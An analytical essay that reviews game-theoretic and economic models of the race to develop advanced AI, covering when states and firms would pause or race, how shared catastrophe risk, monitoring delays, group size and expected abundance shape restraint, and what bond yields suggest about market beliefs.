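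However, in their final table, a country facing a rival that races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so the table doesn't show that racing is in nobody's interest. They take no position on what to do against an opponent who is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to. They also argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. That may well be true, but it can't happen in a game where both sides choose once, at the same time.

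### How bad would a disaster have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out the conditions under which each of these views is right. Two states choose whether to race or pause, and the result depends on four variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, meaning how much better it is to develop the technology first than to see a rival do so safely (from 0 to 1, where 1 is winner-takes-all)
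- the cost of losing control of the AI, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome of the race harder to predict.

The winner's AI is completely safe if the winner paused, but if the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that strikes both states. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of experts, including one in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this severe. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about how much danger racing adds, so the 15% is best taken as an illustration.

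Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time, so with a disaster costing *C*, racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*)

This falls below 0.5 when *C* passes 1.6. The table shows one state's expected payoff at three different costs.

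| | Disaster costs 1 | Disaster costs 4 | Disaster costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the harm from a disaster is set at 1 and a trust dilemma when it is set at 4, with the change at about 1.6. It changes again at about 8.9. When the harm is set at 10, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races, because it might still win and a careful winner prevents the disaster.

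The trust dilemma begins when disaster is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it, which isn't a very high threshold. A government that thought extinction even twice that bad would be well inside the trust dilemma. The model favors pausing by assuming that a careful winner runs no risk, but if a careful winner still ran a 5% risk, the threshold would rise only to about 2.0.

When one state is ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races, a fourth possible outcome alongside both racing, both pausing and the trust dilemma. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%. Both states race if the harm from a disaster is below about 1, and both pause if it is above 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. A leader that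 pauses while its rival races may therefore be acting in its own interest, because it would still win two times out of three.

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. Between evenly matched states, reducing it from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two costs at which the game changes, from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one side always wins in their formulas, so it measures how much luck affects who wins. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners. In *Racing to the Precipice*, raising μ has a similar effect, because skill then matters more than recklessness.

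### Perceived risk decides the game

Governments make these choices based on how dangerous they believe the technology is, not how dangerous it actually is. A government will race towards a disaster it considers impossible, or give up a harmless technology it fears.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar boundary with a model they built at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises governments. Coming first is worth *A*, coming second is worth *B*, and if either country hurries, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. A country that goes slowly against a fast rival comes first with probability *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

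(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slow country has a 25% chance of winning, then both countries going slowly also becomes an equilibrium once the harm from going fast exceeds 2. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

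Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same beliefs about the risks and rewards, but different beliefs can prevent restraint. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the formula from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a risk limit of 10%, below which a country will race whatever the other does. China will therefore race if it puts the risk at 5%, even if the United States puts it at 20%. If the United States knows this, it will race too, even though it believes the risk is twice the limit. Both would still race if the true risk were 50%. Restraint requires both governments to be frightened and each to believe that the other is.

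Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried about AI. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. They also cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. This is weak evidence about the loss that matters in their model. Signing a letter or a declaration requires very little sacrifice, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. None of this evidence shows how much worse a government considers extinction than defeat.

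A race doesn't show which game the racers are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Joining in might be a mistake even for a selfish city. Similarly, a government that races to build AI may be selfish and unafraid of the technology, or it may have misjudged its own interests, and neither explanation requires it to be indifferent to human survival.

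These models also treat a country as a single player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues admit that a US president has elections to win, which may favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. The same problem arises inside a company. Suppose a disaster would be nine times as bad for a country as winning would be good, but the executive running its leading project would gain as much from winning as they would lose by dying. Against a rival that had paused, the country should stop racing once the risk of disaster passed 10%, but the executive would want to continue until it reached 50%.

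## Can self-interested rivals slow down without being forced to?

In most of the race models so far, each side chooses once, without seeing what the other has done. Real rivals have years to watch each other. A country that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and fear of that response may keep both slow.

### Repetition and the last round

Suppose the United States and China play their prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each goes slowly until the other speeds up, then goes fast forever. A country that breaks the deal gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If *d* is the chance that another round follows the current one, breaking the deal doesn't pay as long as

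2*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 1

which means that *d* must be at least 1/3. Neither country has to care about the other.

The deal collapses if both know which round is the last. Nobody can punish them afterwards, so both will go fast in that round. They then have nothing to lose by going fast in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* applies this reasoning to a chain store that faces a new competitor in each of 20 towns. The store would like to scare off later competitors by fighting the early ones, but fighting in the last town is pointless, so it is pointless in the nineteenth, and so on back to the first. The forum post *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* points out that the players only need to know an upper limit on the number of rounds, not the exact number.

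People don't seem to reason this far ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard Raiffa found in informal experiments around 1950 that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" players behaved as the argument predicts. The argument is still a serious worry for AI, because a powerful enough system could make the current round the last one. With the payoffs above, a country that puts the chance of this at more than two in three should go fast, whatever its rival has promised. Restraint should therefore be easiest while everyone thinks the decisive system is far off and get harder as it approaches.

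### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without government intervention. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research raises a threshold at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is always some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. Two firms that have reached the threshold can therefore keep developing without risk if they both keep to speed *g*, which Fudenberg and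 Koh call pacing.

Each unit of a firm's progress raises its profits at the rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Profits grow at α − β if both firms race, but at only *g*(α − β) if both pace. Slowing down together therefore reduces each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Slowing down alone reduces it by (1 − *g*)α, which is more, because the rival keeps racing.

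A firm will accept these costs only if the danger it avoids is greater. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of an endless race by as much as the actual, changing rate does. They find three cases:

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | The firms race, and pacing can't last |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing can last |
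| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing can last, and endless racing can't |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9. For every dollar of current profit, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.345, so pacing would leave both 16% better off. But suppose one firm has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has avoided some risk but lost its lead, and ends up with 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the beginning.

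If the rival had joined in after catching up, the leader would have ended up with 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to do the same. This is a trust dilemma, but in this example the firms don't need much trust to escape it. They can also protect the arrangement with a threat like the one in the repeated game, where both agree to pace until someone breaks the agreement and then race forever. However, the leader has to let its rival catch up, which a government worried about a foreign rival would probably find hard to accept.

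The hazards in the example are rates per unit of time, and the unit can be any length. Fudenberg and Koh set the discount rate at 3 per unit, so if firms discount the future at 10% a year, a unit is 30 years and the cutoffs are risks of disaster of about 1.7% and 3.3% a year. But with a 30-year unit, developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by only about 7% a year. If it instead doubled the firm's profits every year, and a rival developing at full speed reduced them by 30%, the cutoffs would rise to about 16% and 30% a year. Selfish firms in a fast-growing industry would therefore race even when the risk of disaster was very high.

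These firms care only about losing their profits. If their owners valued their own lives as much as all their future profits, both cutoffs would fall by roughly half. Faster safety research also helps, because firms then have less to gain by moving faster than it does. In the original example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, and a steady hazard of 0.9 would rule out endless racing.

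A slowdown is also easier to start early. Systems already above the safety threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so a long pause means a long period of risk with no growth. If the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.9 and firms discount the future at 10% a year, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 3.7 years.

Even when the firms cooperate, the result may not be safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some values of α and the hazard, both firms can make more money by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing.

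### Progress that rivals can't see

A firm can keep to an agreement in public while racing in private, because it builds and uses models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between a firm developing a capability and releasing it, and the rival first sees the capability on release. A firm that cheats can race unseen for the whole delay, and by the time its rival responds, the rival can't catch up.

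Between the two cutoffs, pacing therefore works only if the delay is short enough. Suppose the firms whose profits double every year at full speed discount the future at 50% a year. If the yearly risk of disaster is 18%, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about five and a half months. If the risk is 26%, it is more than three years, because cheating is so dangerous to the firm that cheats. A firm can gain by letting outsiders report on its unreleased models, since this gives its rivals less reason to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

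*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), describes a different problem that arises when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. Both firms eventually stop if each sees immediately when the other does, but they may race until disaster strikes if the news takes too long. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps going, and it is still exposed to any disaster the rival causes.

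Each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. In the main example of *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster would probably strike within a year. Suppose news that one firm has stopped takes two years on average to reach the other. If each firm thinks its rival is less than 9% likely to be willing to stop, both always race. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race forever. Above 17%, a firm has reason to stop first if it expects its rival to keep going until the news arrives. At 50%, the chance that two willing firms never stop is below 5%. These thresholds are low because a firm can expect so little benefit if the race continues.

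A small improvement in monitoring could make it harder for rivals who distrust each other to stop. If each firm thinks its rival is 8% likely to be willing to stop, they can stop together when news of what the other is doing takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive. When it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather wait and check that the other has stopped. When it takes less than 7 months, a firm can stop first because a willing rival will soon follow.

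### When a shared disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a disaster makes no difference to the decision to move first, provided it would strike everyone. Suppose the first firm to launch a superintelligent AI gets something worth 100 if it works, and its rival gets nothing. Launching costs 10. There is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each firm 200. The firm that launches can expect

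0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60

while the firm that lets its rival launch can expect −100. Launching is better by 40, even though it loses money on average. If the disaster costs 2,000 instead of 200, the two figures become −960 and −1,000, and launching is still better by 40. Tan calls the conditions under which firms launch despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". The region grows with the cost of the disaster, because a launch that was once worth making for its own sake becomes a losing one and the firms make it anyway.

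Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. A firm that thinks its own system has a 60% chance of working, and its rival's only 50%, has an extra reason to launch first. That reason is worth 20 if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and 200 if it would mean a loss of 2,000. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid a war, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

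But Tan compares launching only with letting the rival launch, and leaves out the possibility that neither firm launches, which would be worth 0 to both. He justifies this by treating the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that is already under way. If the firm isn't sure that its rival will launch, the size of the disaster matters again. The firm should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 60% likely to launch when the disaster would mean a loss of 200, or less than 96% likely when the loss would be 2,000. Tan's result is the extreme case of Grace's replacement problem, in which replacement is certain.

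In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leading firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. The danger depends on the most advanced system, so the leader's slowdown makes both firms safer until the rival catches up. In Tan's model, a firm can't reduce the danger by holding back, because its rival will then launch an equally dangerous system. Tan also assumes that a single launch decides everything, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that no lead is ever decisive and that a completely safe speed exists. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions favour restraint.

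Companies that release new models every few months and can see and copy much of what their rivals do are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, while a project on the verge of a system that could defeat every competitor is closer to Tan's. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while both sides are far from being able to launch, but near the end, a side that sees it is about to lose may launch an unsafe system in self-defence. One of his remedies is to share the prize, but in the example above, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it.

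### More than two rivals

Safety is a collective good, because a firm benefits from its rivals' restraint whether or not it slows down itself. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups are better than large ones at providing such goods. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson 2008) gives the example of two large firms that would both gain from lobbying. Each gets half the benefit of what it does for the industry, and each notices what the other does, so they have reason to bargain. A member's share falls to a tenth in a group of ten and to a millionth in a group of a million, where nobody notices if one member stops contributing. Large groups therefore need what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward or punish individual members, as a trade union does when it makes membership a condition of employment.

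A handful of leading AI companies is a small group in Olson's sense. But he notes that small groups of firms find it easiest to fix prices when newcomers can't easily enter the industry, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that meetings between people in the same trade end in "a conspiracy against the public". An agreement to slow down could protect both the public and the profits of the companies that sign it. It would last only as long as newcomers couldn't overtake those companies.

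In *Paradox of Group Size*, sociologists Oliver and Marwell reply to Olson that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute, which is why Black Americans have built much larger movements than Armenian Americans. Their reply applies better to a campaign for a slowdown than to the slowdown itself, because a campaign can succeed with only some of its possible supporters, while a slowdown needs every leading developer. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, which needed its one rival to be 17% likely to join in, had several rivals who decided independently, and needed all of them to join. Each would have to be 41% likely to join if there were two rivals, and 70% likely if there were five.

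Even without an agreement, the number of rivals affects how much risk each one takes. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two is usually the worst number. In his model, every firm brings a product to market, and the least restrained product determines whether there is a disaster. When there are many firms, relaxing precautions slightly is less likely to change who wins, so the temptation to do it is less than half as strong with ten rivals as with two.

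Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the opposite. In their model, firms compete to be first and divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning.

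AI companies compete both to be first and to sell products side by side, so neither model is enough to determine whether a third or fourth company makes the race more dangerous. Having fewer companies more clearly helps them reach an agreement, which is the subject of Olson's argument.

### Mistaken beliefs and a government in a hurry

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how dangerous the technology is and where the safety threshold lies. Real firms, like governments, act on the danger they perceive. If two firms mistook a hazard of 0.9 for 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff, they would race no matter how much they trusted each other. If only one firm made this mistake, it would still race, and the other could reduce the danger only while in the lead.

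Polborn finds that the most reckless player determines how much risk everyone takes. Players differ in how much they value victory compared with avoiding disaster, but in equilibrium they all take the same risk. Once one player takes a risk that could destroy everyone, the others gain nothing by being more careful, and are less likely to win. This shared risk must therefore be high enough that even the player who most wants to win has no reason to go further. If the technology gives a large enough advantage to whoever takes the most risk, everyone abandons precautions, even if they all value victory very little compared with what they would lose in a disaster.

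A government that wants speed can push firms towards this outcome without ordering them to do anything. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, suppose government contracts raise the reward for a firm's own progress, α, from 2 to 3. The cutoffs rise to 1 and 1.5, so a steady hazard of 0.9 is no longer enough to make pacing possible. Firms in *Racing to Ruin* fear a rival that will never stop, and a government determined to win whatever the consequences is that kind of rival.

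By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project that put safety first could lead private competitors to be more careful too. A company that could convincingly commit to going slowly would have a similar influence on its rivals, and all the companies might end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support regulation for selfish reasons, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety for speed. An executive who asks for such rules while continuing to race could be acting entirely in the company's interest.

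## Would the prospect of great wealth make people share or scramble?

In most race models, a bigger prize makes rivals take more risks. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks a big enough prize could have the opposite effect. Drexler (2018) told a conference in London that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to people who knew great abundance was coming. He develops the argument in AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title alludes to a Pareto improvement, economists' term for a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

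### Gambling with a thousandfold gain

Suppose two countries each control half the world's resources, and those resources are about to grow by a factor *G*. The countries can split the result equally, or one of them can try to take 90% of it. Drexler measures the value of resources on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling adds the same satisfaction. Suppose too that a country that tries to take 90% and fails ends up back where it started, because the conflict costs it all the growth. An equal split is then worth ln(*G*) to each country, and a successful grab is worth ln(1.8*G*), since 90% is 1.8 times 50%. Trying for 90% pays only if the chance of failure is below

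ln(1.8) / ln(1.8*G*)

If resources grow by half, the limit is 59%, so a country should try even when it will probably fail. If they grow a thousandfold, the limit is 8%.

Growth also makes losing to a rival less frightening. If two countries start with equal resources, the total grows by half, and one takes 90% of it, the other ends up with 70% less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold, the loser still ends up 200 times as rich as it was. Each country therefore has less reason to strike first out of fear that the other will. Sharing for these reasons is enlightened self-interest, which is compatible with business as usual.

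However, the extra gain from taking 90% is the same in both cases. It multiplies a country's resources by 1.8 whatever the total, which is always worth 0.59 on a logarithmic scale. The thousandfold case looks different only because the country has much more to lose if it fails. Drexler concedes the point in a footnote, noting that a logarithmic scale treats a rise from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million. He replies that most people living on $100,000 today would be far more eager for the first rise, because they judge both from their current income. He thinks people who foresee a transformation would be making a single choice of this kind, not a long series of small ones.

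That seems right about most people's wants, although he offers no experiments. It means that extra resources lose value faster than the logarithmic scale implies, and the answer depends heavily on how much faster. The table shows the highest chance of failure at which trying for 90% is still worthwhile.

| How extra resources lose their value | Resources grow by half | Resources grow a thousandfold |
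|---|---|---|
| They don't | 71% | 44% |
| Every doubling adds the same satisfaction | 59% | 8% |
| Every doubling adds half as much as the one before | 47% | 0.04% |

The assumption about failure matters just as much. Suppose the growth will happen whoever wins, and a country that fails gets the 10% it had meant to leave to its rival. On the logarithmic scale, trying for 90% is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 27%, whether resources grow by half or a thousandfold. The prospect of abundance discourages only attempts to take more that would put that abundance at risk. A war between nuclear powers would do that, but lobbying for a bigger share or buying out a competitor probably wouldn't.

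### Rank, fear and broken promises

Some things people fight over don't become more plentiful as output grows, since there can be only one richest person and one most powerful country. Someone who cares only about being ahead gains nothing from an equal split of any size. If a failed grab merely cancelled the growth for both sides, that person would have nothing to lose by trying. Drexler expects general plenty to make inequality somewhat less painful, and imagines a world where billionaires build starships while the poor have only orbital spacecraft, but he admits that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

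A country with nine times its neighbour's resources could also build an army to take the rest, so the neighbour has to consider its security as well as how rich it will be. Drexler believes that purely defensive weapons could keep unequal countries safe from each other, but he leaves the case for this to later work. In the 2018 talk, he wanted draft agreements and contingency plans to be ready before events discredit what he called "business-as-usual policies". Governments that recognize the coming abundance only when a rival is months from controlling it may have no plan for sharing it and little time to make one.

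A promise to share is also hard to enforce, because the winner would have to keep the promise after it no longer needed anyone else. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that workers can now withhold their labour if the offer is too low, but would lose this bargaining power once machines did all the work. Their incomes would then depend entirely on politics and law. Advanced AI might make unbreakable contracts possible, but the parties would have to sign them while they still had something to bargain with.

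### How generous would the very rich be?

Drexler's argument requires only that people be prudent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines the more hopeful argument that abundance would lead people to act on whatever altruism they already have. Most people have some selfish wants and some altruistic ones. The selfish wants are usually easier to satisfy, because a third house adds less to a person's life than the first, while the thousandth child saved from malaria matters as much as the first. On this argument, people would give more of each extra dollar to others as they got richer.

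Even very weak altruism could have a large effect. Suppose a woman would rather spend money on herself until she is spending $1 million a year, and would give away everything beyond that. On $100,000 a year, she would give nothing and look completely selfish. With the same preferences, she would give away 90% of an income of $10 million and 99.9% of an income of $1 billion.

Today's billionaires don't behave as if their selfish wants were nearly satisfied. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Some may be waiting to give later, and many have promised to, so the figure probably understates what they will eventually give. But if they already had nearly everything they wanted for themselves, it would be odd for them to give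 so little now.

Great wealth might not make people mostly altruistic, because selfish wants don't have to run out. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. New technology would also make new luxuries possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of the resources of a very rich civilization to go to whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, and those could be altruistic, ideological or vain. They expect the share spent on altruism to rise, but don't think greater wealth is a strong reason to expect it to become the majority.

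Patience might also favour generosity over time. A family that reinvests a 5% return for a century ends up about 130 times richer than one that starts with the same wealth and spends the return. People who care about what happens long after their deaths have more reason to reinvest, so they should come to own a larger share of the world's wealth. Competition needn't eliminate altruists, because those who plan far ahead have as much reason to gather resources as egoists do. People have found it hard to pass on their values, because children disagree with their parents and charitable foundations drift towards the views of their staff. AI systems that reliably kept their makers' values could remove this obstacle.

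But patient people aren't necessarily altruistic. Someone who hopes to live for 1,400 years has a selfish reason to save for the distant future, and a fanatic may be patient too. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the most important decisions could come before patient people have gained much ground. The process would take generations, so we can infer little from it about how people will act when they see the technology coming.

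A generous minority could still achieve a lot by trading. Suppose most people want a comfortable civilization in the Milky Way, and a few want to fill other galaxies with happy lives. Both groups could get almost everything they want. This is close to Drexler's reasoning, and it fails in similar cases. People who all want unlimited resources have less to offer each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be only about ten times as common among such people as in the general population. Altruists are also easy to blackmail. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her.

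### A race to be rich in time

The opposite forecast is that people who see great wealth coming will scramble for a share before it is too late. The economist Caleb Maresca models this in Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. Every household in the model knows that transformative AI may arrive in any given year. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30%, and AI takes over all human work. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it. A household's share is

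(its wealth / average wealth)^λ

where λ measures how strongly wealth determines the share. If λ is 0, everyone gets an equal share, whatever they own. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more, and if λ is 4, it gets 46% more.

Each household therefore saves heavily to get ahead. But the households are identical, so they all save the same amount and nobody gets ahead. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off if they agreed to save less. Saving starts at around 80% of economic output. Without the competition, people who foresaw the same boom would draw down their wealth for the first 5 to 12 years because they expected to be much richer later.

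Interest rates rise steeply even though people are saving so much, because only ownership of productive capital counts towards a household's share of AI. A household that lends its money out gives up some of that share, so it demands a high rate. The ranges below cover two sets of forecasts of when AI will arrive.

| How wealth affects the share of AI | One-year interest rate | Thirty-year interest rate |
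|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.9% to 16.3% | 12.2% to 12.5% |
| Very strongly (λ = 4) | 10.9% to 18.5% | 13.3% to 15.4% |

These households value consumption on the same logarithmic scale Drexler uses, and they expect growth that would make everyone a thousand times richer in under 30 years. They still scramble, because scrambling doesn't put that growth at risk. A household that saves too much loses some comfort now, while a country that starts a war over AI could lose everything. Drexler's argument and Maresca's are therefore compatible. The same person could oppose an arms race for fear of losing the abundance and still invest every spare dollar in AI companies.

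Maresca admits that an 80% saving rate is extreme, and says that borrowing limits and ordinary habits would moderate it. He also assumes that every household shares the beliefs of forecasters who follow AI closely, although most people probably expect life to go on much as before. In a forum post about the paper, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, he says that people probably have other motives for investing, and that he doesn't mean to make strong claims about welfare. The extra saving builds up capital that would make people richer later even if the AI never came.

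Some people do talk like Maresca's households. By early 2026, people in Silicon Valley were telling each other they had only a few years to escape the "permanent underclass", meaning everyone who fails to get rich before AI makes labour worthless. Scott Alexander ridicules this worry in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He says it comes from well-off people who fear missing out on being oligarchs, and that it makes sense only in a narrow range of futures, because money won't help if AI kills everyone and nobody will need it if AI creates unlimited plenty. Even if a few oligarchs took everything, he expects one of them to give away enough for everyone else to live splendidly, since some AI executives have already pledged part of their wealth to charity.

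Several of Alexander's readers thought this naive. One asked what would happen if the oligarch broke the pledge. Another pointed out that Jeff Bezos had moved to Florida when the state of Washington introduced a tax that would have cost him a tiny fraction of his fortune. But *You Have Only X Years* also urges people to do something admirable because historians in a galaxy-wide civilization will study this period for millions of years. This appeals to vanity as much as to conscience, and it might work on people who would never give anonymously.

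The incentive to scramble also depends on whether people expect their property to survive the transition. *On owning galaxies*, an online essay, says it takes "a huge lack of imagination" to expect that people will be able to trade shares in OpenAI for moons and galaxies. It is hard to see why anyone would honour old shares if AI overturned the political order, and voters could tax the winners if it didn't. Buying shares is still a sensible precaution for anyone who sees even a modest chance that present wealth will count, so the argument may not stop many people from scrambling.

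### How savers respond to the end of the world

Economists have studied how the prospect of catastrophe affected saving in the past. Joel Slemrod reasoned that someone who expects a nuclear war has less reason to put off buying what they want. His *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982) compares American saving rates since the Second World War with measures of how threatening the world looked, and finds that people saved much less when the threat was greater. He didn't regard the tests as conclusive. The version published as *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) uses several measures of fear, including the Doomsday Clock, on which a group of atomic scientists shows how close it thinks humanity is to disaster. The clock had moved only about a dozen times by then, so a few coincidences could have produced much of the pattern.

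Evidence on individuals is more persuasive. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for differences in income, background and psychology. They may still have differed from others in ways the surveys missed. But the result fits the business-as-usual prediction fairly well, because it suggests people who feared nuclear war adjusted their household budgets.

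The same logic gives a forecast for AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that both great wealth and extinction should make people save less. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years has little reason to go without now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract lenders. In the simplest version of the theory,

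real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *k* × growth

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, and *k* measures how fast extra consumption loses its value (1 on the logarithmic scale). If people came to expect growth of 30% a year instead of 2%, the rate would rise by 28 percentage points. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add another 5.

Inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries support the link between interest rates and growth. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's expectations in March 2026, when Halperin discussed the gap in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative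 AI* (2026). If most investors don't expect AI to transform or end their lives, their ordinary behaviour isn't evidence of how people who do expect it would behave.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect more of what they already have may save less, but people who expect a cure for ageing might save more to make sure they can afford it.

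### Bond prices around AI releases

Investors do seem to react to AI news, but in the unexpected direction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields (the yearly return from buying a bond and holding it) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

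The July 2026 version of the paper also sorts the releases by what happened to forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The predicted date of human-level AI moved closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of the other 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases that looked like good news for AI progress. If the release dates had been random, a change that large would have turned up less than 1% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side, and about 4% of the time in a window of 30. A different test, which shifts the bond data in time instead of shuffling the dates, gives 3% and 12%. The pattern holds when any one release is left out, but leaving out two or three particular releases can make it statistically insignificant.

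On the simplest reading, the average release led investors to expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such plenty that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if faster AI progress made either outcome seem less likely, so other economists have looked for different explanations. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that good news about AI makes US government debt safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around the release of models that companies keep to themselves but rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

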